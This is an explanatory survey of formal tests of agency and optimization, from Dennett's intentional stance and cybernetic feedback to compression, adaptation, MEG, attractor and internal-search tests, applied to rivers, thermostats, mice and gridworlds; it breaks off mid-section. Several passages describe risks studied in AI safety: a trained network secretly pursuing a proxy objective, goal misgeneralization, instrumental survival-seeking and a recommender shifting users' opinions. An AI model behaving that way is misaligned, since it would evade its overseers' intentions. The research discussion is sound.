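# Thermostats, rivers, natural selection, markets and corporations as hard cases for formal tests of agency

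## What is a formal test of agency, and what can a borderline case show about it?

A formal test of agency is a definition that sorts systems into agents and devices and is precise enough to apply step by step. An agent is a system whose pursuit of a goal explains its behaviour. For example, a dog that digs under a fence, then tries the gate when the ground is too hard, is trying to get out. A device is a system that can be described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal, such as a doorbell that rings when someone presses the button. Dogs and doorbells are easy to classify without a test, but systems such as rivers, thermostats, natural selection, markets and corporations look like agents under one description and devices under another.

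The question is old in biology. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces a twentieth-century debate about why living things seem to have purposes of their own, while artifacts get theirs from outside. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) starts from physics. The laws of physics are the same whether or not a volume of space contains a human, yet a volume with a human in it is usually far more dangerous, and we cannot tell from physics alone which feature makes it so.

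Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want a test of agency because a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in situations its designers never anticipated. It may also seek resources or its own survival as a means to that goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds that modellers often assume which parts of a system are agents, and that a wrong assumption can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis.

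### Dennett's three stances

Several of the tests start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the system's material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. (If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, the design stance fails and the predictor has to go back to physics.)

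The intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then expects it to pursue those wants based on those beliefs. Dennett's example is predicting that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook.

From this Dennett concluded that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the full sense of the word. He raised an objection himself. One could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the prediction that it will stay put would come true every time. Dennett answered that the strategy gives us no predictive advantage here, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing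 and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a more definite condition, based on the unity that a goal gives to behaviour. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. These episodes have the goal of getting food in common, but they probably share no physiological feature that is found in them and nothing else.

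A harder objection is that humans might count as believers only to observers who can't predict them in any other way. Dennett credits Robert Nozick with imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from the motion of particles, and so would have no use for the intentional stance. Dennett replied that although anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, how well it works is an objective fact, and the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them.

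Formal tests have not settled this dispute. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the physical and intentional stances into a calculation, leaving the design stance aside. Their method gives the probability that a system is an agent from the point of view of one particular artificial reasoner, and they accept that the answer depends on the observer.

### Purpose as feedback

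Nearly forty years before *True Believers*, the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines) proposed a test that did not refer to beliefs. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only an object's output and its relation to the input, and deliberately ignores what is inside the object. It first separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy of its response, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event.

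The three conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague. They made the idea more precise with negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. Signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot. In this sense, a torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose, but a clock does not, even though its maker had one, because its movement does not tend toward any final condition. A roulette wheel is deliberately designed to be purposeless. They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, a cat runs toward where the mouse will be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

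This proposal was attractive because it made purpose scientifically respectable. It doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, and a fully deterministic machine can qualify. But it states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, and then allows for purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick for any correction. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the proposal's definition of behaviour, as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, also covers a static object with other things moving around it.

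### Five concepts behind the tests

Later tests draw on decision theory, probability and the mathematics of causation, and five concepts from those subjects come up again and again.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an output for each input. For example, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20 percent is following a policy.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system is supposed to prefer. Suppose the same person values staying dry with empty hands at 10, staying dry with an umbrella at 8 and getting wet at 0. If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it at home is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, so taking it is better when p is above 0.2. Exactly the same behaviour can therefore be described as that of a device following the 20 percent rule or that of an agent acting on these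 three values. Much of the argument about borderline cases arises because both descriptions are so often available.

A test of agency can use Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability given evidence. The hypothesis H is "this system is an agent", and the evidence E is the system's behaviour. The rule is P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E). For example, suppose it rains on one night in five, and the pavement is wet on nine mornings in ten after rain and, because of street cleaning, on one morning in ten after a dry night. A person who finds the pavement wet should put the probability that it rained at 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent.

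A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, such as from rain to wet pavement and from wet pavement to people slipping. An intervention sets one variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Hosing down the pavement makes people slip and has no effect on the rain. A mechanism intervention is a lasting change to how one variable depends on others, which the system being tested has a chance to learn about. For example, someone might build a roof over the pavement so rain no longer wets it, and people who walk there every day will learn to leave their umbrellas at home.

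Kenton and colleagues combine most of these concepts in a small example. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square, and a patch of ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Going right therefore has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left has 0.3. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two expected utilities swap, and a mouse that was after the cheese will start going left. They regard this kind of change in behaviour as the mark of an agent.

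### Five disputed systems

A river flows around fallen trees and reaches the sea from many starting points, as if it had a destination, but gravity and the slope of the ground explain its path. A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature. Orseau and colleagues consider it a very close call whether a thermostat is an agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of what it does. Natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings so well that biologists ask what a trait is for, but it has no foresight. A market moves goods to where they are scarce and recovers from shocks, even if no buyer or seller aims at that result. A corporation signs contracts and sets prices to make a profit, and economics textbooks treat it as a single agent, but perhaps only the people in it are pursuing goals.

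These systems are useful because the tests give different results for them. Two tests that agree about dogs and doorbells may be detecting different properties, and the difference would show only in a case that has one property without the other.

### How a bottle cap and a liver changed a definition

A dispute about optimization, the steering of events toward some preferred result, gives a good example of a hard case at work. It began with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, who proposed to count an outcome as optimized when it is both preferred and improbable. One takes all the possible outcomes, ranks them by preference, and counts those that are at least as good as the one that happened. The score, in bits, is

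log₂ (number of all outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

Eight books can stand on a shelf in 40,320 different orders. If the owner likes alphabetical order best and the books are in that order, the score is log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. If only one possibility in a million is as good as the outcome, the score is about 20 bits.

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2018) criticized definitions of optimization that compare what happens with what would have happened if the system were absent or behaving at random. Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill. With the cap on, the water stays put, so the cap would seem to be optimizing for water in the bottle. It would also get an absurdly high score. If each molecule in a half-litre bottle could equally well be anywhere in a room of 50 cubic metres, keeping a single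 molecule inside would be worth about 17 bits. The bottle holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so this crude count credits the cap with more than 10²⁶ bits. Filan argued that the cap is just a rigid object, and that the optimizer was whoever designed it.

Filan gave his colleague Abram Demski much of the credit for the example, and admitted that it does not defeat Yudkowsky's full proposal. Yudkowsky had added the condition that no better description should make talk of optimization unnecessary. We don't need to suppose that a coin wants to come up heads if we can say that it always does, and we don't need to call the cap an optimizer if we can call it a "rigid object of a certain shape". But Filan was uneasy with relying on this condition, because a system might be perfectly predictable from its source code and still be optimizing. So he offered a second example that the condition does not rule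 out.

Filan's liver is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and as long as the rest of his body works as it does, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to make him much richer. His liver therefore counts as optimizing his bank balance under a test that compares outcomes with and without the system. Filan thought it was clearly better to say that the liver breaks down waste products and makes proteins, and he concluded that a good definition would have to refer to a system's inner workings. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had produced such a definition.

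Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, answered both examples by changing the definition to apply to a whole physical system. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations into a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it along the way. The capped bottle doesn't qualify because its starting set and target set are the same, namely the configurations with the water inside, and a molecule placed outside shows no tendency to go back in. In the liver example, Flint agreed that a person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, but he declined to say which part of it does the optimizing. He compared the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

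Flint's definition counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The research group Dovetail accepts this kind of result in its wiki page *Defining optimization* and treats agents as the more interesting class of optimizers. Kenton and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that Flint leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. An engineer needs to know this to decide which component to inspect.

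### Two standards for a wrong verdict

By the first standard, a verdict is wrong if it conflicts with intuition. Filan rejected the verdict on the liver because it seemed wrong to him, and appeals of this kind are common. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues against purely behavioural tests partly on the grounds that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent.

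Intuition works well for clear cases of agency, where nearly everyone agrees, but it is a poor guide to disputed ones, where people's intuitions and definitions differ. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that a thermostat has agency because it compares a temperature with a setting and does not appraise what matters. Yet *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI do extend agency to thermostats. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we cannot judge whether a system has agency without first choosing where to draw its boundary, which causal variables to use, which goals to count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour to count as adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for one whose goal is 20 degrees. Their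 argument is philosophical and has no formal proof, but if it is even roughly right, intuition cannot settle the disputed cases.

Under the other standard, a verdict is wrong if it misleads someone who relies on it. Someone who believed that a liver works for money would wrongly expect it to change its behaviour when its owner moved to a job with a different pay scheme. Filan had a more serious case in mind, in which engineers train a neural network by rewarding it for good results and, without their knowledge, it comes to search for actions that score well on its own measure, which has so far agreed with the reward. If a test classifies the network as a mere device, they may deploy it and find it steering toward something they never wanted. Errors like this can spread, since other people build on the definitions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, bases its account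 of agency on that of Kenton and colleagues.

A test can also mislead by including too much. In a review published beneath Flint's essay, the reviewer argues that "optimizing system" is the wrong category for thinking about AI risk because it covers pandemics, runaway global warming and the collapse of the vacuum in a particle accelerator, which call for different remedies. The reviewer thinks the category leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer toward its target in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The objection is to using Flint's definition to identify dangerous AI systems, not to his handling of the bottle cap.

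Both standards apply to each of the five disputed systems, and they can give different answers. Calling a river an agent sounds wrong to most people, but the mistake does no harm to someone who only wants to know whether the water will still reach the sea after a landslide. It becomes harmful if they then expect the river to change course to avoid a dam that nobody has built yet.

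## How do the main tests reach a verdict?

The five main tests need different kinds of evidence. The compression test needs only a record of what the system did. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also needs a way to find out what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. The adaptation test requires an experimenter to change the world and give the system time to learn about the change. The attractor test requires following a whole physical system from many starting points, and the internal-search criterion requires knowing which algorithm the system runs internally.

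### The compression test

Orseau and colleagues start from a record of a system's inputs and outputs, one pair per time step. Someone must already have decided where the system ends and its surroundings begin. They then compare how well two large families of hypotheses predict the outputs.

In the device family, each hypothesis is a rule that turns past inputs and outputs into probabilities for the next output. The family as a whole gives the record a probability M_d, the weighted average of what its members predict:

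M_d = sum over all rules d of (weight of d) × P(outputs given inputs and d)

In the agent family, each hypothesis is a utility function. The tester works out which actions would yield the most long-run utility, and assumes that the system takes one of these best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so a single mistake does not rule out a goal. The tester then averages the probability of the record over the utility functions and the possible values of ε to get M_g, the probability of the record under the agent family as a whole.

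Orseau and colleagues consider the two families equally likely in advance, so Bayes' rule reduces to

P(agent given the record) = M_g ÷ (M_d + M_g).

If the record has a probability of 0.003 under the agent family and 0.001 under the device family, the probability that the system is an agent is 75 percent.

The test favours simpler hypotheses by giving them more weight. In its most general version, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write in a fixed programming language gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. A system is therefore more likely to count as an agent when its goal is short to describe and the list of reactions that would produce the same behaviour is long. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, which plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly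 a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. Something that only reacts can therefore still be an agent by this test.

The weights can also bias the verdict. If they don't penalize computing time, any agent can be described as a device with only a fixed added penalty, because the device family includes a program that takes any goal and calculates the best actions for it. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing computing time as well, which gives such devices less weight. But the agent family's planning isn't penalized, so now everything may look like an agent. They propose to compensate by doubling the penalty on goals, for example by changing a goal's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). They don't derive the size of this correction from a deeper principle, and a close verdict could depend on it.

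The experiment used a gridworld, a small world of square cells where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had just four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four), which makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each. That allows 4²⁴ deterministic rules, on the order of 10¹⁴. Instead of weighting these rules by length, the experiment used a predictor that learns a habit for each situation. In a new situation, it gives every move a probability of 1/4. Once it has seen the triangle make a move there, it gives that move 2/5, and after a repetition 1/2. The device view therefore gives low probability to the triangle's first moves in each new situation, whereas a goal predicts sensible moves even in places where the triangle has never been.

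The table gives −ln M for six paths. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
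| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The straight path to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but that balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was stronger evidence for agency than the detours were against it.

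The last two rows show how much the verdict depends on the list of hypotheses. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that occasionally do so. Without them, the agent view scored 92.1, and the test would have classified the triangle as a device. For the random path, giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either family. The test cannot return "neither", so it assigned a 92 percent probability to the random mover being a device.

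Orseau and colleagues left open how well these verdicts match human judgement. Kenton and colleagues raise two further problems. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice can already be described in one bit, so attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description. The test also uses only what the system actually does, so it can classify a lucky accident as purposeful.

### The adaptation test

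Kenton and colleagues illustrate the lucky accident with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. No other size would reduce the flow more, so the rock looks like a system with a goal. But if someone widens the pipe, the rock stays the same size, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger plug.

To turn this contrast into a procedure, the modeller lists the variables that matter and pairs each with a mechanism variable. The listed variables, called object-level variables, describe what happens in a single round, such as the mouse's move. A mechanism variable determines how its object-level variable depends on its causes in every round. In the three-square example, the object-level variables are the mouse's move, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the slipperiness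 of the ice, and the probability that the cheese is on the right.

The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one of them and watches the other. If the second variable responds, the experimenter draws an arrow to it from the first. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Going right then has an expected utility of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and going left has 0.7, so a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will learn to go left. The experimenter therefore draws an arrow from the slipperiness of the ice to the mouse's policy.

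The mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese, however, and the test has to separate what a system wants for its own sake from what merely helps. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects anything further along.
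- The response vanishes when V no longer affects anything further along.

The edge from the cheese probability to the policy passes the test. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, the mouse has no reason to adapt because its choice makes no difference. The edge from the ice fails, because a mouse that gets cheese wherever it ends up will ignore the ice. The procedure labels the variable at the start of a terminal edge a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake, and the variable at the end a decision. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents.

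Kenton and colleagues apply this to the safety analysis of a system that recommends content. Earlier work had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. The ordinary diagram seemed to confirm this. But if the user model is built from data on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. In that case, by the adaptation test, the system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

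The procedure also provably recovers the true diagram of agents, decisions and utilities under five assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy after every intervention, and must break ties the same way each time. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The decisions and utilities of different agents must form separate clusters in the diagram. Two agents that share a utility function violate this assumption, and the procedure merges them into one. Finally, only decisions may have incoming terminal edges.

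Hard cases put this final assumption in question. In the part of the proof about variables that are not decisions, Kenton and colleagues concede that the procedure might at first draw a terminal edge into one of them, then use the assumption to rule the edge out. The theorem therefore assumes that whatever adapts in this way is deciding something. They acknowledge that the procedure may produce false positives without the stronger assumptions. If a price or the frequency of a gene turned out to have an incoming terminal edge, the procedure would label it a decision, but the theorem would give a sceptic no reason to agree.

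The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse seems to value a square for its own sake. If it leaves out the mouse's move, the square where the mouse ends up becomes the decision instead. It also matters, most of all for thermostats, whether the modeller counts the process that created the system as part of it.

A reader of the online summary by Kenton and colleagues objected that physical systems do not divide neatly into policies and other variables. A spinal reflex, for example, may or may not count as a policy. One of the researchers replied that the method does rely on such a division, but that repetition supplies a natural one. The researcher considers the test valuable mainly because someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes vague arguments precise even if nobody does.

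MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make the same point more forcefully in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although two of them had worked on the adaptation test. One can diagram the same mouse, with the same causes and effects, with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the diagram that includes them. Their own measure works without mechanism variables and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

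### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MEG measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's choices. The modeller picks out the variables that might be decisions and proposes a utility function. The modeller must then work out what behaviour that function predicts, which is difficult because a system can pursue a goal incompetently.

MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by considering every level of average utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each level they take the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This avoids any assumption about the system beyond how well it does. MEG is then the score of whichever of these policies predicts the system best, compared with a uniform guess:

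MEG = max over predictors q of the average of Σ [ln q(choice) − ln (1 ÷ n)]

q(choice) is the probability the predictor gave to the choice the system made, given what the system could observe, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and the average is over the system's actual behaviour. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Their version of the mouse example has no ice. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best predictor also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the predictor is certain and always right, so MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

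These numbers can serve as evidence that a system is goal-directed rather than random. After ten moves, the typical odds in favor of goal-directedness are about 7 to 1 for the mouse that moves correctly 80 percent of the time and 1,024 to 1 for the perfect mouse.

A policy that chooses at random scores 0, and no policy can score more than the sum of ln n over all its decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A system with a single choice between two options can therefore score at most 0.69, so it is risky to compare systems that face problems of different sizes. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. Reversing them doesn't either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they mention that one could give it a negative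 score.

If nobody knows what the system might want, the modeller can name target variables and search all the utility functions that depend on them. When the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three functions need considering: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it one square towards the cliff. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment, the agent departed from its best move with a probability that rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and its MEG for the best utility function the search found fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

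The other experiment kept the agent's behaviour optimal and made its task easier, by extending the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the true reward are lower for the larger goals because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path much better. (With one goal square, the search did worse than the true reward. It trains a neural network to represent the utility function and can get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound.)

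MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's MEG score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. They therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. Leaving out the variable that a system is really directed toward makes the score misleadingly low. Two policies that differ only in their first move can end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be infeasible for large problems.

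### The stone that wants cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and MEG is their main target. They imagine a stone in place of the mouse. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is already the best it could do to get the cheese, and it might seem to pursue the cheese perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is always zero for a utility function that the system cannot affect. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most random of them is the uniform guess, so the test compares the uniform guess with itself. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this may resolve the case of the stone. They add that when a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed toward the cheese. That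 is true, but it isn't a problem if we take zero to mean that there is no evidence of a goal.

In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The same calculation gives zero if the target variable is where the mouse ends up. But if the modeller makes the mouse's route the target, a mouse that always goes left gets a positive score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result here depends on how one sets up the model.

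The objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by offering the mouse different foods. But if the mouse has only ever encountered cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" predict the same moves and get the same score. MEG can even give the wrong description a higher score. In CliffWorld, when the goal covered four squares, the utility function that rewarded only the nearest ones scored higher than the reward that the agent was actually optimizing. An engineer who relied on that result would underestimate the range of outcomes that satisfy the agent.

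Rajcic and Søgaard also object that such measures don't distinguish having no goal from being unable to reach one. They point to a possible remedy in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), which compares a model's performance with the best it could do given its abilities. For instance, a model that has to build a tower of a certain height must be able to measure blocks. If it measures them badly but does everything else as well as its measurements allow, it still gets the full score of 1, while random performance gets 0.

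Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid. Each mouse's best move now depends on the other's, which creates a loop in the causal graph. MEG's definition assumes a graph without loops. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, which is a serious limitation for applying the measure to a market.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that MEG describes how well a model fits a system rather than a property of the system. The two views are closer than they sound, because MacDermott and colleagues themselves describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides. Once the variables are fixed, any two observers can check how well a utility function predicts the system's choices. Dennett made a similar point about the intentional stance.

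### The attractor test

The attractor test applies Flint's definition from *The ground of optimization*. The analyst picks a closed physical system, a starting region and a smaller target set, and checks whether the system still reaches the target after a disturbance. The definition requires neither a utility function nor a boundary between the system and its environment.

A program that calculates the square root of two, for example, starts with a guess x and repeatedly moves x slightly downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which reaches its lowest point, zero, where x² = 2. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next steps correct for the change and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the starting region, but that is too broad, because a guess of −1 leads to −1.414.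 Every starting region has such a boundary, and a system pushed past it no longer heads for its old target.

Billiard balls rolling around a table fail the test because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite fails because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

Flint uses three further properties to describe the systems that pass. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo, and how strong they can be, without changing where it ends up. A ball rolling into a valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier blocks its path. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier.

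Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves. A tree grows toward its full size and sprouts again after someone cuts it down, but it can't be divided this way because no one part of it makes the rest grow.

A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target while leaving it as robust as before. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot take a vase somewhere else. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells.

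The definition sets no threshold for how much smaller the target set must be. The universe as a whole moves toward disorder, for example, but nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, so Flint counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system or not one at all. Strictly speaking, no system meets the definition forever, because every power supply runs out, so Flint suggests adding a time limit or assuming an outside source of power.

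The reviewer who objected to "optimizing system" as a category for AI risk also found the robustness half of the definition redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its starting region, the system must still reach the target. On this reading, the test detects what mathematicians call an attractor, and robustness is just the size and shape of the starting region. Kenton and colleagues add that retargetability does not obviously help to locate the agent within the system, because intervening on almost any variable will change the outcome.

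### The internal-search criterion

Unlike the other four tests, the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) requires knowing how a system works inside. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The test therefore takes a description of the algorithm and gives a yes or no. A chess program that lists the available moves, predicts what would follow each one and picks the move with the highest score is an optimizer.

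A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. Most neural networks that classify images are not optimizers either. The algorithm that trains them is one, because it searches for settings that reduce the number of errors.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system uses in its search from its behavioural objective, which its behaviour appears to optimize. Even a brick has a behavioural objective if we allow "score 1 for doing whatever this brick does, and 0 for anything else". Every test based on behaviour therefore needs a way to exclude trivial objectives like this one. The compression test penalizes goals that take a long time to write down, and MEG lets the modeller leave the system's own actions out of the target variables. The internal-search criterion avoids the problem because a brick contains no objective that it uses in a search.

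A system's internal workings could also matter for safety. Suppose engineers train an AI system to find the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The system may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, but it would behave the same way in training, so a record of the training runs can't show which goal it learned. If it learned to look for red things, it might skilfully make its way to the wrong object in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. An experimenter could distinguish the two goals by repainting the doors, but only after thinking to vary the colour.

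AlphaGo's policy network shows how far the internal-search criterion can diverge from the compression test. The network counts as an agent under the compression test because "it wants to win at go" is such a short description of its play. Under the internal-search criterion, it counts as an agent only if training has produced some hidden search within it, rather than just a mapping from positions to moves, and we could not tell which from its games alone.

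Hubinger and colleagues offer no procedure for detecting search, and they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But the networks only sorted data points into groups, so there was no search or plan to find.

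Researchers have had more success with a language model that moves around a grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on mazes in text form. The model made more mistakes when mazes were larger or had more walls, which could reflect limited ability as easily as a weak goal. When a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were toward the key.

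They then trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and used them to recover a rough map with the model's position and the goal, along with several of its upcoming moves. An optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense might well contain a map and a plan. But the definition requires the model to compare several routes and score them, and the classifiers did not show it doing this.

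## Does a river pursue a goal?

Almost nobody thinks that a river or a falling stone is an agent, so they serve as control cases. A test that counts them as agents is too lax to be a test of agency, even if it detects something else worth knowing.

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti come close to dissenting in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*. They allow for a loose sense in which agency is everywhere, including in a river that wears away its banks. Their own definition is stricter and requires an agent to take in information, build a model of its surroundings and use the model in later interactions. But they set a very low standard for a model, and accept that even a single electron could in principle meet it. By that standard, whether a river is an agent would depend on whether the shape of its bed, which past floods have carved and which steers the next one, counts as a model.

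### Water on its way to the sea

*The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. The starting region is every position in the valley, and the target set is the low points where the ball can come to rest. The ball will still reach one of these points if it is pushed, but not if it is turned into a cube.

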